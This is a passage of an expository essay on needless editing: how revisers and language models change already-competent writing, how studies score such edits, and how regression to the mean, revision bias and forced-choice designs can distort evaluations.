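Editors who know the rule against needless changes do not always follow it. Mossop describes a study by Alexander Künzli, who recorded ten professional translators thinking aloud while they revised a legal translation. Some said they should not make unnecessary changes even as they were making them. Others looked for a different wording before deciding whether anything was wrong with the existing one. A teacher of legal translation judged four of the ten revised versions to be worse than the draft.

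One of Künzli's translators went back over his changes and asked himself whether each was necessary. His version was the second best, but he also spent the longest on it, which may have helped more than the check did. Tiredness also seems to have mattered, because translators who revised the legal text after two other texts made it worse.

Asking editors to give a reason for each change provides a similar check, but someone has to judge the reasons. Jackie, for example, replaced "So" with "Therefore" because "So" seemed weak to her. Her reason is mostly a preference, though it sounds like a diagnosis, and a reader of the essay might have had no trouble with either word.

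### Grading revisers

Translation services have tried to measure needless changes as part of staff assessment. Arthern (1987), in *Four eyes are better than two*, explains how he graded 12 revisers at the Council of the European Communities. For each reviser he examined 200 "interventions", by which he meant places where the reviser had changed the translation or had failed to correct it when it needed correcting. He sorted them into four categories:

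- *X*: a substantive error that the reviser left or introduced
- *F*: a formal error that the reviser left or introduced, but that doesn't distort the overall meaning
- *U*: an unnecessary change
- *C*: a necessary correction or an improvement in readability

The reviser's score was *S* = *X* + *F*/2 + *U*/3, and a lower score was better. The table applies this formula to three of the revisers in 1980–81, with some counts worked back from Arthern's rounded figures. The last column uses a simpler formula, *X* + *F*, which he tried in 1991.

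| Reviser | *X* | *F* | *U* | Original score | *X* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| G | 11 | about 4 | about 3 | 14 | about 15 |
| A | 2 | about 4 | about 57 | 23 | about 6 |

Reviser A's original score is 2 + 4/2 + 57/3 = 23. A left or introduced far fewer substantive errors than G but scored worse because of needless changes. When the formula excludes those changes, A scores much better than G. Mossop reports that the overall order changed little when Arthern compared the two formulas on 14 revisers, but the weight given to needless changes can decide an individual editor's result.

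Arthern chose the weights after some experimenting, and he alone decided which changes were unnecessary. At the conference where he presented the scheme, Muriel Vasconcellos argued that needless changes should perhaps count for less because training might reduce them. *Session 1* (1987), a summary of the discussion, also records that Jean Datta asked whether many documents would be better left untouched. Arthern's scores can't be used to answer this because he didn't score the unrevised translations. His category *X* also combines errors the reviser missed with errors the reviser introduced, and only the introduced errors make a text worse.

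Counting 200 interventions also makes a reviser's score depend on the quality of the draft. Suppose a reviser corrects every error and makes one needless change per page. On a poor draft with nine errors per page, 20 of the 200 interventions will be needless and the score will be about 7. On a good draft with one error per page, 100 will be needless and the score will be about 33. Arthern classed scores up to 10 as outstanding and scores above 25 as merely good, so the same habits would earn a much lower grade on the better draft.

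Van Rensburg's formula avoids this problem by relating the counts to the length of the text:

*Q* = 1,000 × (necessary corrections − errors overlooked or introduced − half the unnecessary changes) ÷ number of words

Major errors count double, whether the reviser corrects, overlooks or introduces them. Only 3 of the 30 revisers scored above zero, but the other 27 didn't necessarily make the translation worse, because the formula also subtracts errors they overlooked in the draft. Based on the average counts, the untouched draft would have scored about −119, lower than the worst reviser's −100. Interpreting the scores therefore requires a no-change baseline. If a draft had no errors, leaving it untouched would score zero, the highest possible score.

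The revisers had guidelines to keep changes to a minimum, but more experienced revisers did not make significantly fewer unnecessary changes or introduce significantly fewer errors. The nine highest scorers made slightly more unnecessary changes than the nine lowest, averaging 5.9 against 4.4. They scored higher mainly because they made more than twice as many necessary corrections. These figures come from one short passage, but they are a reason to report unnecessary changes separately as well as in a combined score.

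## What do language models do to writing that is already good?

Language models usually change a text more than a human reviser would, and they make many of the same changes whatever the text. It is harder to show that this damages good writing, because most studies measure how much a text changed but not whether readers think it got worse. One 2026 study separates strong texts from weak ones, but a statistical effect could explain part of its findings.

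### Strong and weak abstracts

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* starts from 45 published computer science papers. Each has two abstracts, the published one and one that a model generated to match its content. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve all 90, once with general advice about what an abstract should contain and once with a detailed rubric. Software then scored each abstract before and after editing on five dimensions:

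- *Agency*: sentences make it clear who does what, with few passives
- *Economy*: the text has few abstract nouns, long strings of nouns or filler words
- *Structure*: the subject, verb and object come early and close together
- *Coherence*: neighbouring sentences share words and subjects, and new information comes late in the sentence
- *Framing*: the text signals contrasts, says why a problem matters and puts the main claim in a suitable place

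The researchers split the abstracts at the median separately for each dimension, so an abstract could be in the upper half for agency and the lower half for coherence. The table shows average percentiles before and after the models edited the abstracts using the rubric.

| Dimension | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 26 → 60 (+34.5) | 75 → 71 (−3.7) |
| Economy | 24 → 42 (+18.1) | 74 → 79 (+4.8) |
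| Structure | 26 → 45 (+19.5) | 76 → 73 (−2.7) |
| Coherence | 25 → 36 (+10.5) | 74 → 60 (−13.9) |
| Framing | 33 → 50 (+17.1) | 76 → 64 (−12.1) |

Across the five dimensions, the lower half rose from an average percentile of 26.8 to 46.7, while the upper half fell from about 75 to 69. The upper half clearly declined in coherence and framing. Its small losses in agency and structure were not statistically significant, and its gain in economy was barely significant.

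The researchers conclude that models make bad abstracts average and good abstracts worse. The claim about good abstracts is stronger than the results, which show a significant loss on two dimensions, a gain on one and no clear change on the other two. In their discussion, the researchers mention the loss of coherence but not the similar loss of framing. No one read the edited abstracts to check whether those with lower coherence scores were harder to follow.

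The gains also warrant some caution because the models' rubric described what the software would measure. The software measures agency partly by how often writers use "I" or "we" to introduce a claim, so a model that changes "The results suggest" to "We find" raises the score whether or not readers benefit. When the models received only the general advice, the average gain in agency was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. Economy and framing still improved significantly, while structure and coherence did not.

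### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean could have lowered the scores of strong abstracts and raised those of weak ones even if the editing had no effect on quality. An extreme score is usually partly due to chance. For example, software that looks for repeated words would give the caretaker's notice credit for starting two sentences with "The water". Changing one of them to "The supply" would lower the score without making the notice less clear to residents. Texts picked for their high scores tend to have more than their share of such lucky features, so rewording removes more of them than it adds. Low-scoring texts tend to have fewer, so rewording tends to raise their scores.

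The size of the effect depends on how closely the scores before and after editing correlate. If the average and the spread stay the same, then

expected score after editing = *r* × score before editing

where *r* is the correlation and both scores are in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose *r* is 0.6. A text that starts at +1 has an expected score of +0.6 after editing, and a text that starts at −1 has an expected score of −0.6. The strong text seems to have lost 0.4 and the weak one to have gained 0.4, although the editor has done nothing for the texts on average. An editor who changes nothing leaves every computed score as it was, so *r* is 1 and there is no regression. More rewriting generally means a lower correlation, and so a larger apparent loss for strong texts and a larger apparent gain for weak ones.

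Regression to the mean alone predicts that high scorers fall about as far as low scorers rise. To test this prediction on the study of abstracts, we can split the changes in the two halves into an overall shift (their average) and a movement towards the middle (half the gap between them). In agency, for instance, the lower half gained 34.5 points and the upper half lost 3.7, so the overall shift was a gain of 15.4 points and the movement towards the middle was 19.1.

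| Dimension | Overall shift | Movement towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | +15.4 | 19.1 |
| Economy | +11.4 | 6.6 |
| Structure | +8.4 | 11.1 |
| Coherence | −1.7 | 12.2 |
| Framing | +2.5 | 14.6 |

Regression to the mean alone would leave the average score across all abstracts almost unchanged. The models raised average scores for agency, economy and structure, so regression can't fully explain those results. Average scores for coherence and framing changed little, and those are the only dimensions on which strong abstracts scored significantly lower after editing. Regression alone could therefore explain all the evidence that models made good abstracts worse.

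The losses could still be real rather than an accident of scoring. A model that rewrote every abstract to the same moderate level of coherence would produce the same averages, and the best abstracts would have become less coherent. The spread of the scores can help distinguish these explanations. It narrows if the model is making texts more alike, but stays the same under regression to the mean alone, because other texts replace those that leave the top and bottom of the range.

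*Voice Under Revision*, the study of 300 personal narratives, did measure how much the texts varied before and after rewriting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features of style, with a median reduction in variance of 26%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the variation on 60% and 74% of the features, respectively. Models can therefore make texts more alike than regression to the mean would. But the features were things like word length and punctuation, and making stories more alike in these ways need not make any of them worse.

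An evaluator can avoid mistaking regression to the mean for damage from editing by selecting texts on one measure and scoring both the originals and the edited versions on another. Suppose one group of readers selects abstracts it rates one standard deviation above average, and a second group then rates both versions. If the two groups' ratings correlate at 0.6, the second group will rate the originals about 0.6 standard deviations above average. If it rates the edited versions the same, the editing made no difference on average. Comparing the second group's ratings of the edited versions with the first group's ratings of the originals would wrongly suggest a loss of 0.4 standard deviations.

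A control group of texts also helps. When people rate the texts, the unedited originals work well as a control, because rating them again shows how much scores drift without editing. This doesn't work with scoring software, which gives an unchanged text the same score every time. A better control for software is a paraphrase by someone who rewords the text without trying to improve it. If the scores of strong texts fall as much after the paraphrase as after the model's edit, the model has done them no more harm than arbitrary rewording would.

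### What people did to the same abstracts

The abstract study also includes 869 sessions in which people with relevant expertise revised one of the same abstracts, knowing that reviewers would decide whether to accept the result. The researchers divided the keystrokes into nearly 4,000 continuous stretches of editing and sorted these into four types: adding, cutting, replacing and restructuring. They then compared what each type of edit did when the text scored in the lowest quarter and when it scored in the highest.

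In the highest quarter, every type of edit lowered the average score on every dimension, although 4 of the 20 results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers conclude that people tend to make the best abstracts worse, but regression to the mean is an even better explanation here than it was for the models. When people replaced words, agency rose by 0.47 in the lowest quarter and fell by nearly as much, 0.43, in the highest. Across all the sessions, human editing changed the average score on each dimension by less than 0.02. The records therefore give little reason to think that people were especially bad at editing good passages, or that models were worse at it than people.

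Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote an abstract changed how some people edited it. The experiment randomly varied whether editors were told. Among those with a master's degree or higher, learning that an AI had written the text reduced restructuring from 38% of edits to 22% and raised the replacement of words and phrases from about 23% to 41%. Learning that a person had written it raised restructuring from 25% to 36% and reduced replacement from 36% to 18%. Disclosure made little difference to less educated editors, except that they cut somewhat less when told that the text was AI-written.

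The researchers attribute this to stigma against AI text. Editors might also think that a model organises an abstract well but chooses words badly, in which case replacing words would be sensible. Either way, the study shows that a fair comparison of human and model editors has to control what the editors know about the author, though it doesn't show whether disclosure made the finished abstracts better or worse.

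In another experiment, the researchers took 200 of the human edits and asked the models to improve the same stretch of text. People had changed a whole sentence or more in 37% of cases. The models did so in 86% of cases with the general advice and 89% with the rubric. When the researchers told the models to stay within the scope of the human edit, the figure fell to 53%.

Limiting the scope also halved the average gain on low-scoring abstracts, from 9.1 percentile points with the rubric to 4.5. It made no significant difference to high-scoring abstracts on any dimension, but these had lost only about one point on average with the rubric, so there was little loss to prevent. Changes in coherence were again consistent with regression to the mean. With the rubric, low scorers gained 5.3 points and high scorers lost 5.3. Limiting the scope reduced these changes to a gain of 3.5 and a loss of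 2.8, as expected with less rewriting.

### Student essays from before ChatGPT

Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far models move a text from what its author wrote. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received expert feedback and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' versions with the students' second drafts. They used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, and expand it. The last two require new text, so their results are weak evidence about editing.

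The researchers compared vocabulary using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against their first drafts. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7. Under the "minimal" instruction, the three models' averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.62.

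Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary in the minimal-edit condition than in the general-revision condition, probably because of how the minimal-edit instruction was worded. The instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length of the essay but not the number of changes. Since the researchers never asked for small edits, these results are not evidence that models ignore such requests.

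In the "minimal" revisions, where the models were told to rewrite without making an essay longer, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. In the caretaker's notice, a change of this kind might turn "ring me and I'll bring some bottles up" into "convenient bottled water is available on request", and residents would no longer know whom to ask.

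The grammar instruction came closer to testing whether the models would make only the changes they were asked for. The researchers turned each draft into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it moved after editing. When the models had only the essay and the grammar instruction, the average shifts were tiny, from 0.010 to 0.013. With expert feedback added, they rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Much of the shift seems to come from a conflict between the instruction to correct grammar and the feedback, which covered content as well as wording.

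A small average shift can hide a serious change to an individual essay. Claude Haiku's "grammar" edit of the essay that doubted whether America was ready for self-driving cars reversed the student's reason and added that the country is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The student had not said what would make America ready, so the edit also changed the conclusion. In another essay, the student listed several objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini's general revision replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect. These examples were selected, so they show that such damage happens but not how often.

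Large changes are not harmful in themselves. An expert had pointed out faults in these first drafts, and some may have needed extensive rewriting. The students' second drafts are also an uncertain standard. Sommers found that inexperienced writers often changed only words even when they sensed a larger problem, so some of the students' small revisions may have left larger problems unfixed. The comparison measures how differently students and models revise, but without readers' ratings it can't show who revised better. The models were also each company's small, cheap versions, and larger ones might have followed the instructions more closely.

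The same researchers' 100-person experiment was about writing with a chatbot, not editing a finished draft. The share of essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. Participants who used the chatbot mainly for information or advice wrote essays that resembled the unaided ones.

### Larger models and later tests

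Larger models also make extensive changes. *Voice Under Revision* measured how three models changed 13 features of style, such as word length and the frequency of contractions. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, GPT-5.4 moved these features by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.45. Each feature moved in the same direction under all three models. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%, and words that give reasons, such as "because", became rarer.

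Averaged over the models, the shift was 1.11 standard deviations with a prompt to "improve" the text and 1.16 with a prompt only to "rewrite" it. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift to 0.76. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5.4 made more difference than that request, cutting the shift by more than half.

The researcher also tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. The stories averaged only 244 words, which makes matching by style harder, and a reader who knew the plot could still match them easily. The low rates show a loss of recognisable style, which matters much more to some authors than to others.

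The title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests the opposite. The edits in that study followed a wide range of instructions, such as "Simplify this text" and "Make this more specific", which call for different changes. The uniform direction in *Voice Under Revision* may therefore be partly due to its three broad prompts. But some habits persisted despite the varied instructions. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" was about 21 times as common.

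Models leave some texts unchanged when the task is to correct errors. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of minimal grammatical correction, GPT-5.4 made no edits to about 37% of texts when it received them one at a time and 45% when it received them in large batches. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share stayed around 36% or 37%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many texts needed no correction. A model that left 37% unchanged must have edited some texts needlessly if half were already correct, but must have missed some errors if only a quarter were.

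Language models may not be able to reliably reword a text without changing its meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) had Gemma 4 31B rewrite 80 short passages. The instructions were to keep every factual claim and qualification, and to reword every sentence except one, which contained a deliberate change of meaning such as "some streams" becoming "all streams". A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20.

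That is a high rate, but the review counted possible shifts, and some may have been too slight to mislead anyone. The model also had to reword sentences that were already fine, so the result is better evidence of the risk of unnecessary rewriting than of how often a model damages text it is free to leave alone. Most of the evidence here on large commercial models comes from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which date from early 2026, and later models may edit differently.

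### Proofreading and rewriting arguments

Professional proofreaders set a higher standard for comparison than students who revise their own essays. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) used 656 essays by Asian university students learning English, all of which had already been edited by five experienced proofreaders. ChatGPT-4o and two small open models proofread the original essays, and the researchers compared the vocabulary and grammar of all the versions.

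The proofreaders and the models both made neighbouring words fit together more naturally, as measured by how strongly the words are associated in ordinary English. The proofreaders achieved more than half of the models' gain on this measure while increasing the number of different words in an essay by less than one on average, compared with 17 to 20 for the models. The models also added many more adjectives before nouns, so that "the social problem" became "a significant social problem". In one essay, "I often can smell" became "I often catch a whiff", which corrects the word order but makes the smell sound fainter and more fleeting.

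Some of this apparent over-editing may reflect different instructions rather than different judgment. Both the proofreaders and the models had to correct errors and unsuitable wording until the essay was fully intelligible, but only the proofreaders were told not to rewrite the text, add content or change its organisation. The five proofreaders also differed among themselves. On the same eight essays, the lightest editor changed an average of 40 words per essay and the heaviest nearly 60.

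*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compares how people and models edit arguments to make them more appropriate for a discussion. People tended to group changes that depend on each other into one self-contained edit that preserved the meaning, while models often scattered several edits through the text and noticeably changed its meaning. The researchers trained a model to edit more like people do, which is one of several ways to reduce over-editing.

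Scattered edits are harder for an author to check. Suppose a model edits the caretaker's notice by adding a sentence that tells residents to run the kitchen tap, and by changing "until it runs clear" to "until the tap runs clear" in the sentence before. If the caretaker accepts only the second change, residents won't know which tap the notice means. A single edit containing both changes would avoid this.

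People ask models to strengthen arguments as well as proofread. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several open models improve argumentative texts, including three successive drafts of the self-driving car essays. Llama 3.1, the strongest of the models, usually merged sentences and used longer words. It also added headings to some texts and sometimes invented references when the original already cited some. One student claimed that a self-driving car could get confused by its GPS and drive down a flight of stairs, and the model neither explained nor removed the claim. These rewrites could look more polished while keeping a weak argument or adding a false source.

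Grouping the essays by draft rather than by score makes it possible to compare weaker and stronger texts without regression to the mean. Persuasiveness and coherence gained most on the second draft for both Llama 3.1 and OLMo, although Huber and Niklaus had expected the first draft to gain most and the third to gain least. The results therefore don't support a rule that better drafts gain less from editing. However, language models supplied the ratings, and nobody established that the third drafts were competent writing.

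In blind comparisons, two reviewers also judged originals against Llama 3.1's rewrites for 20 texts from each collection. On average, they preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that a model's changes can please readers. But they agreed on only 66% of the texts. If each had chosen the rewrite 79% of the time at random, they would have agreed on about 67% (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21). Both reviewers generally preferred the rewrites, but they agreed no better than chance on which texts the model had made worse.

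## Can human readers tell an improvement from a change?

Readers can recognise an improvement, but they may prefer a version for reasons unrelated to its quality. They may know which text is the revision and expect it to be better, or they may have to choose one when neither seems better. Even when an evaluation avoids both problems, readers often disagree, and it can be hard to tell why.

### The appeal of a revised version

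People tend to think something is better if they believe that someone has revised it. Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues (2019) named this tendency in *The revision bias*, a Harvard Business School working paper. In their first study, business students rated their own revised résumés higher the more the résumés had changed. Other people then judged originals falsely labelled as revisions to be better than revisions falsely labelled as originals, according to the abstract in Lewis's research digest *Department of duh* (2019).

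The second result doesn't show that the students had made their résumés worse. Suppose a revision is really better by *q* rating points, and the label "revised" is worth *b* points to whichever text carries it. Then

- with correct labels, the revision leads by *q* + *b*
- with swapped labels, the revision leads by *q* − *b*

The observers rated the revisions lower than the originals when the labels were swapped, so *b* was larger than *q*. The students may have improved their résumés a little, but the label had a larger effect on the ratings.

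An evaluator who always uses correct labels measures *q* + *b*, and can't separate the real improvement (*q*) from the label's effect (*b*). Showing some readers swapped labels would separate them. If the revision leads by 0.9 points with correct labels and trails by 0.3 with swapped ones, the real improvement is 0.3 points and the label adds 0.6. Hiding the labels is simpler and doesn't require deceiving readers.

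In other studies by Garcia-Rada and colleagues, people preferred revisions that were trivial, that changed nothing or that were objectively worse. *Latest Isn't Always Greatest* (Blanding, 2022) describes one in which people chose between selfie sticks that extended to 24 and 16 inches. Only 15% chose the shorter stick, but about 31% did when it was labeled "newer". Most people still chose the longer stick despite the label, but they could easily compare the lengths, and differences between two competent versions of a paragraph are seldom as obvious.

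The label may also make people less critical. Players of a video game labelled "version 5" reported more enjoyment and fewer bugs than players of the same game labelled "version 2". A reader who knows that an editor has improved a text might likewise look less carefully for new mistakes. However, playing a game is very different from reading a paragraph, and the résumé study is the closest to editing.

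Other labels can count against a text. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) found that novice reviewers were biased against conference papers labelled as resubmissions, which suggests to a reader that another conference has already rejected the paper. The size and direction of a label's effect depend on what the label implies, so an evaluator can't correct labelled ratings by subtracting a standard bonus from every revision.

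### Knowing that a model did the editing

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested how much it matters whether readers know the source of a text. They recruited 69 people with some expertise in machine learning and used 150 peer-reviewed papers from before ChatGPT. Each paper had three abstracts: the authors' own, a rewrite of it by Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same small model wrote from the full paper. About half the readers knew the source of each abstract.

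When readers saw all three abstracts and chose a favourite, they picked the model-edited one 45% of the time overall and 55% of the time when they knew the source. This implies that they picked it roughly a third of the time when they didn't know, about the same as chance. Readers who had to guess the source were right in 35 of 98 cases, also close to one in three. The preference for model-edited abstracts therefore seems to have come largely from knowing the source. Perhaps readers liked the idea of a human author using a machine to polish the prose.

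Readers also rated one abstract from each set before seeing the others. When they weren't told the source, they rated the edited abstracts higher than the originals on clarity (0.82 against 0.63 on a scale from −2 to 2), but slightly lower on trust, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness. Each kind of abstract received only about 33 ratings, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Akpinar and colleagues say that readers rated edited abstracts most favourably on clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, but in their own estimates, these abstracts ranked last on conciseness, whether or not readers knew the source.

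Akpinar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated identical texts far more positively when the texts were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI".

### Rating one text at a time

In the simplest blind design, each reader sees only one version of a text. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, asked 30 economists to each judge ten papers by doctoral students, five in the original version and five after language editing. The economists judged the edited versions more favourably. Because nobody saw both versions of the same paper, they could not have spotted the changes and assumed they were improvements.

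This design resembles ordinary reading, since residents see only one notice in the hall. But ratings also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the edit. Some readers are stricter than others, and some topics interest them more. An evaluator needs many ratings to find a small difference among all this variation. A common rule of thumb is

ratings needed for each version ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the improvement in standard deviations of the ratings. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If editing raises ratings by half a standard deviation, 64 ratings of each version are enough. If it raises them by a tenth, the study needs 1,600. Replacing "it" with "the water" in the caretaker's notice is a real improvement, but it would be hard to detect in this way.

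### Blind pairs and forced choices

Comparing two versions of the same text removes differences in topic and makes small edits easier to notice. Miletić and Falk (2026) used this design in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* with 200 paragraphs from language-technology papers published in 2022. GPT-3.5 had "improved" each paragraph in response to one of ten prompts that researchers commonly use. Twenty researchers in the field compared the versions without knowing which was which, and two of them judged each pair.

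| Quality | Average preference for the edited version (from −2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 |
| Excitement | 0.25 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 |

The preferences for clarity and excitement were modest, and the preference for trustworthiness was not statistically significant. Miletić and Falk chose the paragraphs from those the model had changed most, so these results may not apply to lighter edits.

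The readers had to answer "strongly A", "slightly A", "slightly B" or "strongly B", with no option for "no difference". Even so, many pairs showed no clear preference, presumably because different answers cancelled out. Some readers said in interviews that they felt less sure of their "slightly" answers. An evaluation that counts every "slightly" as a win would give those doubtful answers the same weight as confident ones.

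Forcing readers to choose between the original and the edited version can make an editor look useful when most of its edits are neutral. Suppose three editors each edit 100 passages, and readers always recognise a real improvement or degradation. When a change is neutral, they choose at random or lean slightly towards the edited version because it sounds more polished.

| Editor | Better | Neutral | Worse | Wins if readers choose at random on neutral changes | Wins if they pick the edited version 60% of the time |
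|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | 10 | 85 | 5 | 52.5 | 61 |
| Pointless | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Harmful | 5 | 85 | 10 | 47.5 | 56 |

With a slight lean, even the harmful editor wins most of the comparisons. In general,

apparent win rate = share improved + *t* × share neutral

where *t* is how often readers choose the edited version when the change is neutral. On competent writing, most changes are likely to be neutral, so *t* can matter more than the editor's skill.

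Adding readers doesn't remove a bias toward edited versions. If each reader has a 60% chance of choosing the edited version of a neutral pair, a majority of three will choose it about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A larger panel measures the 60% preference more accurately, but taking a majority vote makes the edited version almost certain to win.

A version that 60% of readers prefer is sometimes slightly better, but the preference alone doesn't show why they prefer it. Readers of the caretaker's notice might prefer "discoloured" to "brown" because it sounds more official, and then do exactly the same things with their taps. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what the text is for.

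A "no difference" option lets readers report neutral changes directly. The mostly harmless editor would then have 10 wins, 5 losses and 85 ties, which is much more informative than a win rate of 61%. However, a tired reader can choose "no difference" every time. An evaluator can check for this by mixing in pairs of identical texts, which readers should mark as ties, and pairs where one version has an obvious planted fault, where readers should prefer the other version.

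### What acceptance means in a mock peer review

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, did let readers report a tie, but counted ties as failures. They asked 297 people, most with some background in computer science, to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. Some people edited published abstracts, and others edited versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. The human editing sessions described in the previous section appear to come from this experiment.

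Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original on a slider from 0 (worse) to 100 (better), with 50 meaning equally good. Hazra and colleagues counted a score above 50 as a vote to accept, and accepted an edited abstract if it got at least two votes.

| Abstract given to the editor | Accepted when the editor didn't know the source | Accepted when the editor knew the source |
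|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o's abstract | 70.6% | 77.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so people seem to have brought both kinds of abstract to a similar standard. The experiment can't show how well a model edits, because people did all the editing.

Taken literally, the results in the first row mean that nearly three-quarters of the edits improved abstracts already published at leading conferences, but several features of the experiment make that doubtful. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the abstract, but they did know which version was edited, so the revision bias could have raised that version's score. They also had to say whether the edited abstract did "adequate justice" to the research, and a reviewer who thought it did might have moved the slider above 50 without thinking it better than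 the original.

The majority rule also inflates the figures. If three reviewers vote independently and each accepts 66% of abstracts, a majority will accept about 73%. Hazra and colleagues also offered most reviewers a bonus of $8 for a score within 10 points of the median of three. The bonus rewards careful reading, but it also rewards guessing what others will say, so agreement between these reviewers would be weak evidence that they were right.

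Reviewers were more likely to accept heavily edited abstracts. Bigger edits may have improved the abstracts more, but the revision bias could produce the same pattern, as it did when the business students rated their résumés. A no-change baseline would have helped separate these explanations. If reviewers had also scored some unaltered published abstracts labelled as edited, any scores above 50 would have shown how much the label alone raised them.

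Counting ties as rejections has the opposite effect to a forced choice. With accurate readers, it would give the mostly harmless editor in the invented example a score of 10% instead of 61%. An evaluation should therefore report wins, ties and losses separately, so that a neutral change counts as neither a success nor a harm.

### Professional writers on edited drafts

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, combined expert editing with a blind comparison. They hired 18 writers formally trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, most often to fix awkward wording, poor sentence structure, needless explanation and clichés. The results show what editing can do for flawed AI drafts, not for competent human prose.

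Twelve of the writers later ranked sets of three versions of a paragraph, shown in shuffled order: the model's draft, another writer's edit of it, and the model's own edit of it. Nobody judged a paragraph they had already seen. Three writers ranked each of 200 sets, with no ties allowed.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by a model | 1.99 |
| Unedited draft | 2.51 |

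Readers ranked the writers' edits first 65% of the time and the unedited drafts last 60% of the time. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, so professional editing helped these drafts, and the models' edits also helped, but less.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also propose training models on such pairs, assuming that readers will prefer the edited version. That assumption is reasonable for these paragraphs, though the writer's edit still failed to come first in about a third of the rankings. It would be riskier for competent writing, where there is less to repair.

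Agreement between the judges was lower than it looks. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a value of 0.505 for Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, and call it moderate. But three people who rank at random will have an average *W* of about 0.33. For three judges,

*W* = (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' rankings. If the researchers calculated *W* for each paragraph's three judges, 0.505 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.26.

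The general preference for edited versions is enough to explain that correlation. If judges put the writer's version first and the draft last as often as the real judges did, but regardless of the paragraph, their rankings would also have an average correlation of about 0.26. The real judges therefore agreed that editing usually helped, but there is no sign that they agreed on which paragraphs it hadn't improved. The same was true of the two reviewers who compared Llama 3.1's rewrites with the original arguments.

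The writers also differed over what needed editing. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they chose overlapped with a score of 0.57 out of 1, which fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same kind of fault. One called "an unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me" purple prose, another called it a cliché, and the third left it alone.

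Better paragraphs received fewer edits, but even the best received some. Paragraphs with a quality score of 2 out of 10 had 10.2 edits on average, while those with a score of 10 had 2.4. The researchers had adjusted the scores for each writer's strictness, so a 10 doesn't mean that the writer found nothing wrong. Still, the results suggest that people whose job is to edit a text will usually find something to change. A ranking of whole paragraphs can't show whether the two or three edits to the best ones were worth making.

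### Judging each edit separately

Readers can judge individual edits if they see two versions of a passage that differ in only one change. They still don't need to know which is the original. This is the most direct way to measure repair and harm rates, because readers judge a serious mistake separately from any improvements. For example, an editor might clarify the sentence about the washing machine but also delete "about" from "about noon". Readers might well prefer the edited notice as a whole, even though the second change makes it worse.

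Separate judgments might also reduce the revision bias. Garcia-Rada and colleagues found support for the idea that the bias is stronger when people think about something as a whole. They did not test this idea on text edits, so their finding is only a reason to try separate judgments.

The main drawback of judging edits separately is the number of judgments required. Three readers judging each of the 8,035 edits in Chakrabarty and colleagues' collection would make 24,105 judgments, compared with 600 rankings in the blind test. Readers could judge a random sample instead, but they would still need the surrounding text, and changes that depend on each other would have to stay together. Some effects also appear only over a whole text, such as the loss of the caretaker's voice when every contraction disappears. To catch both kinds of harm, an evaluator needs some judgments of separate edits and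 some of complete versions.

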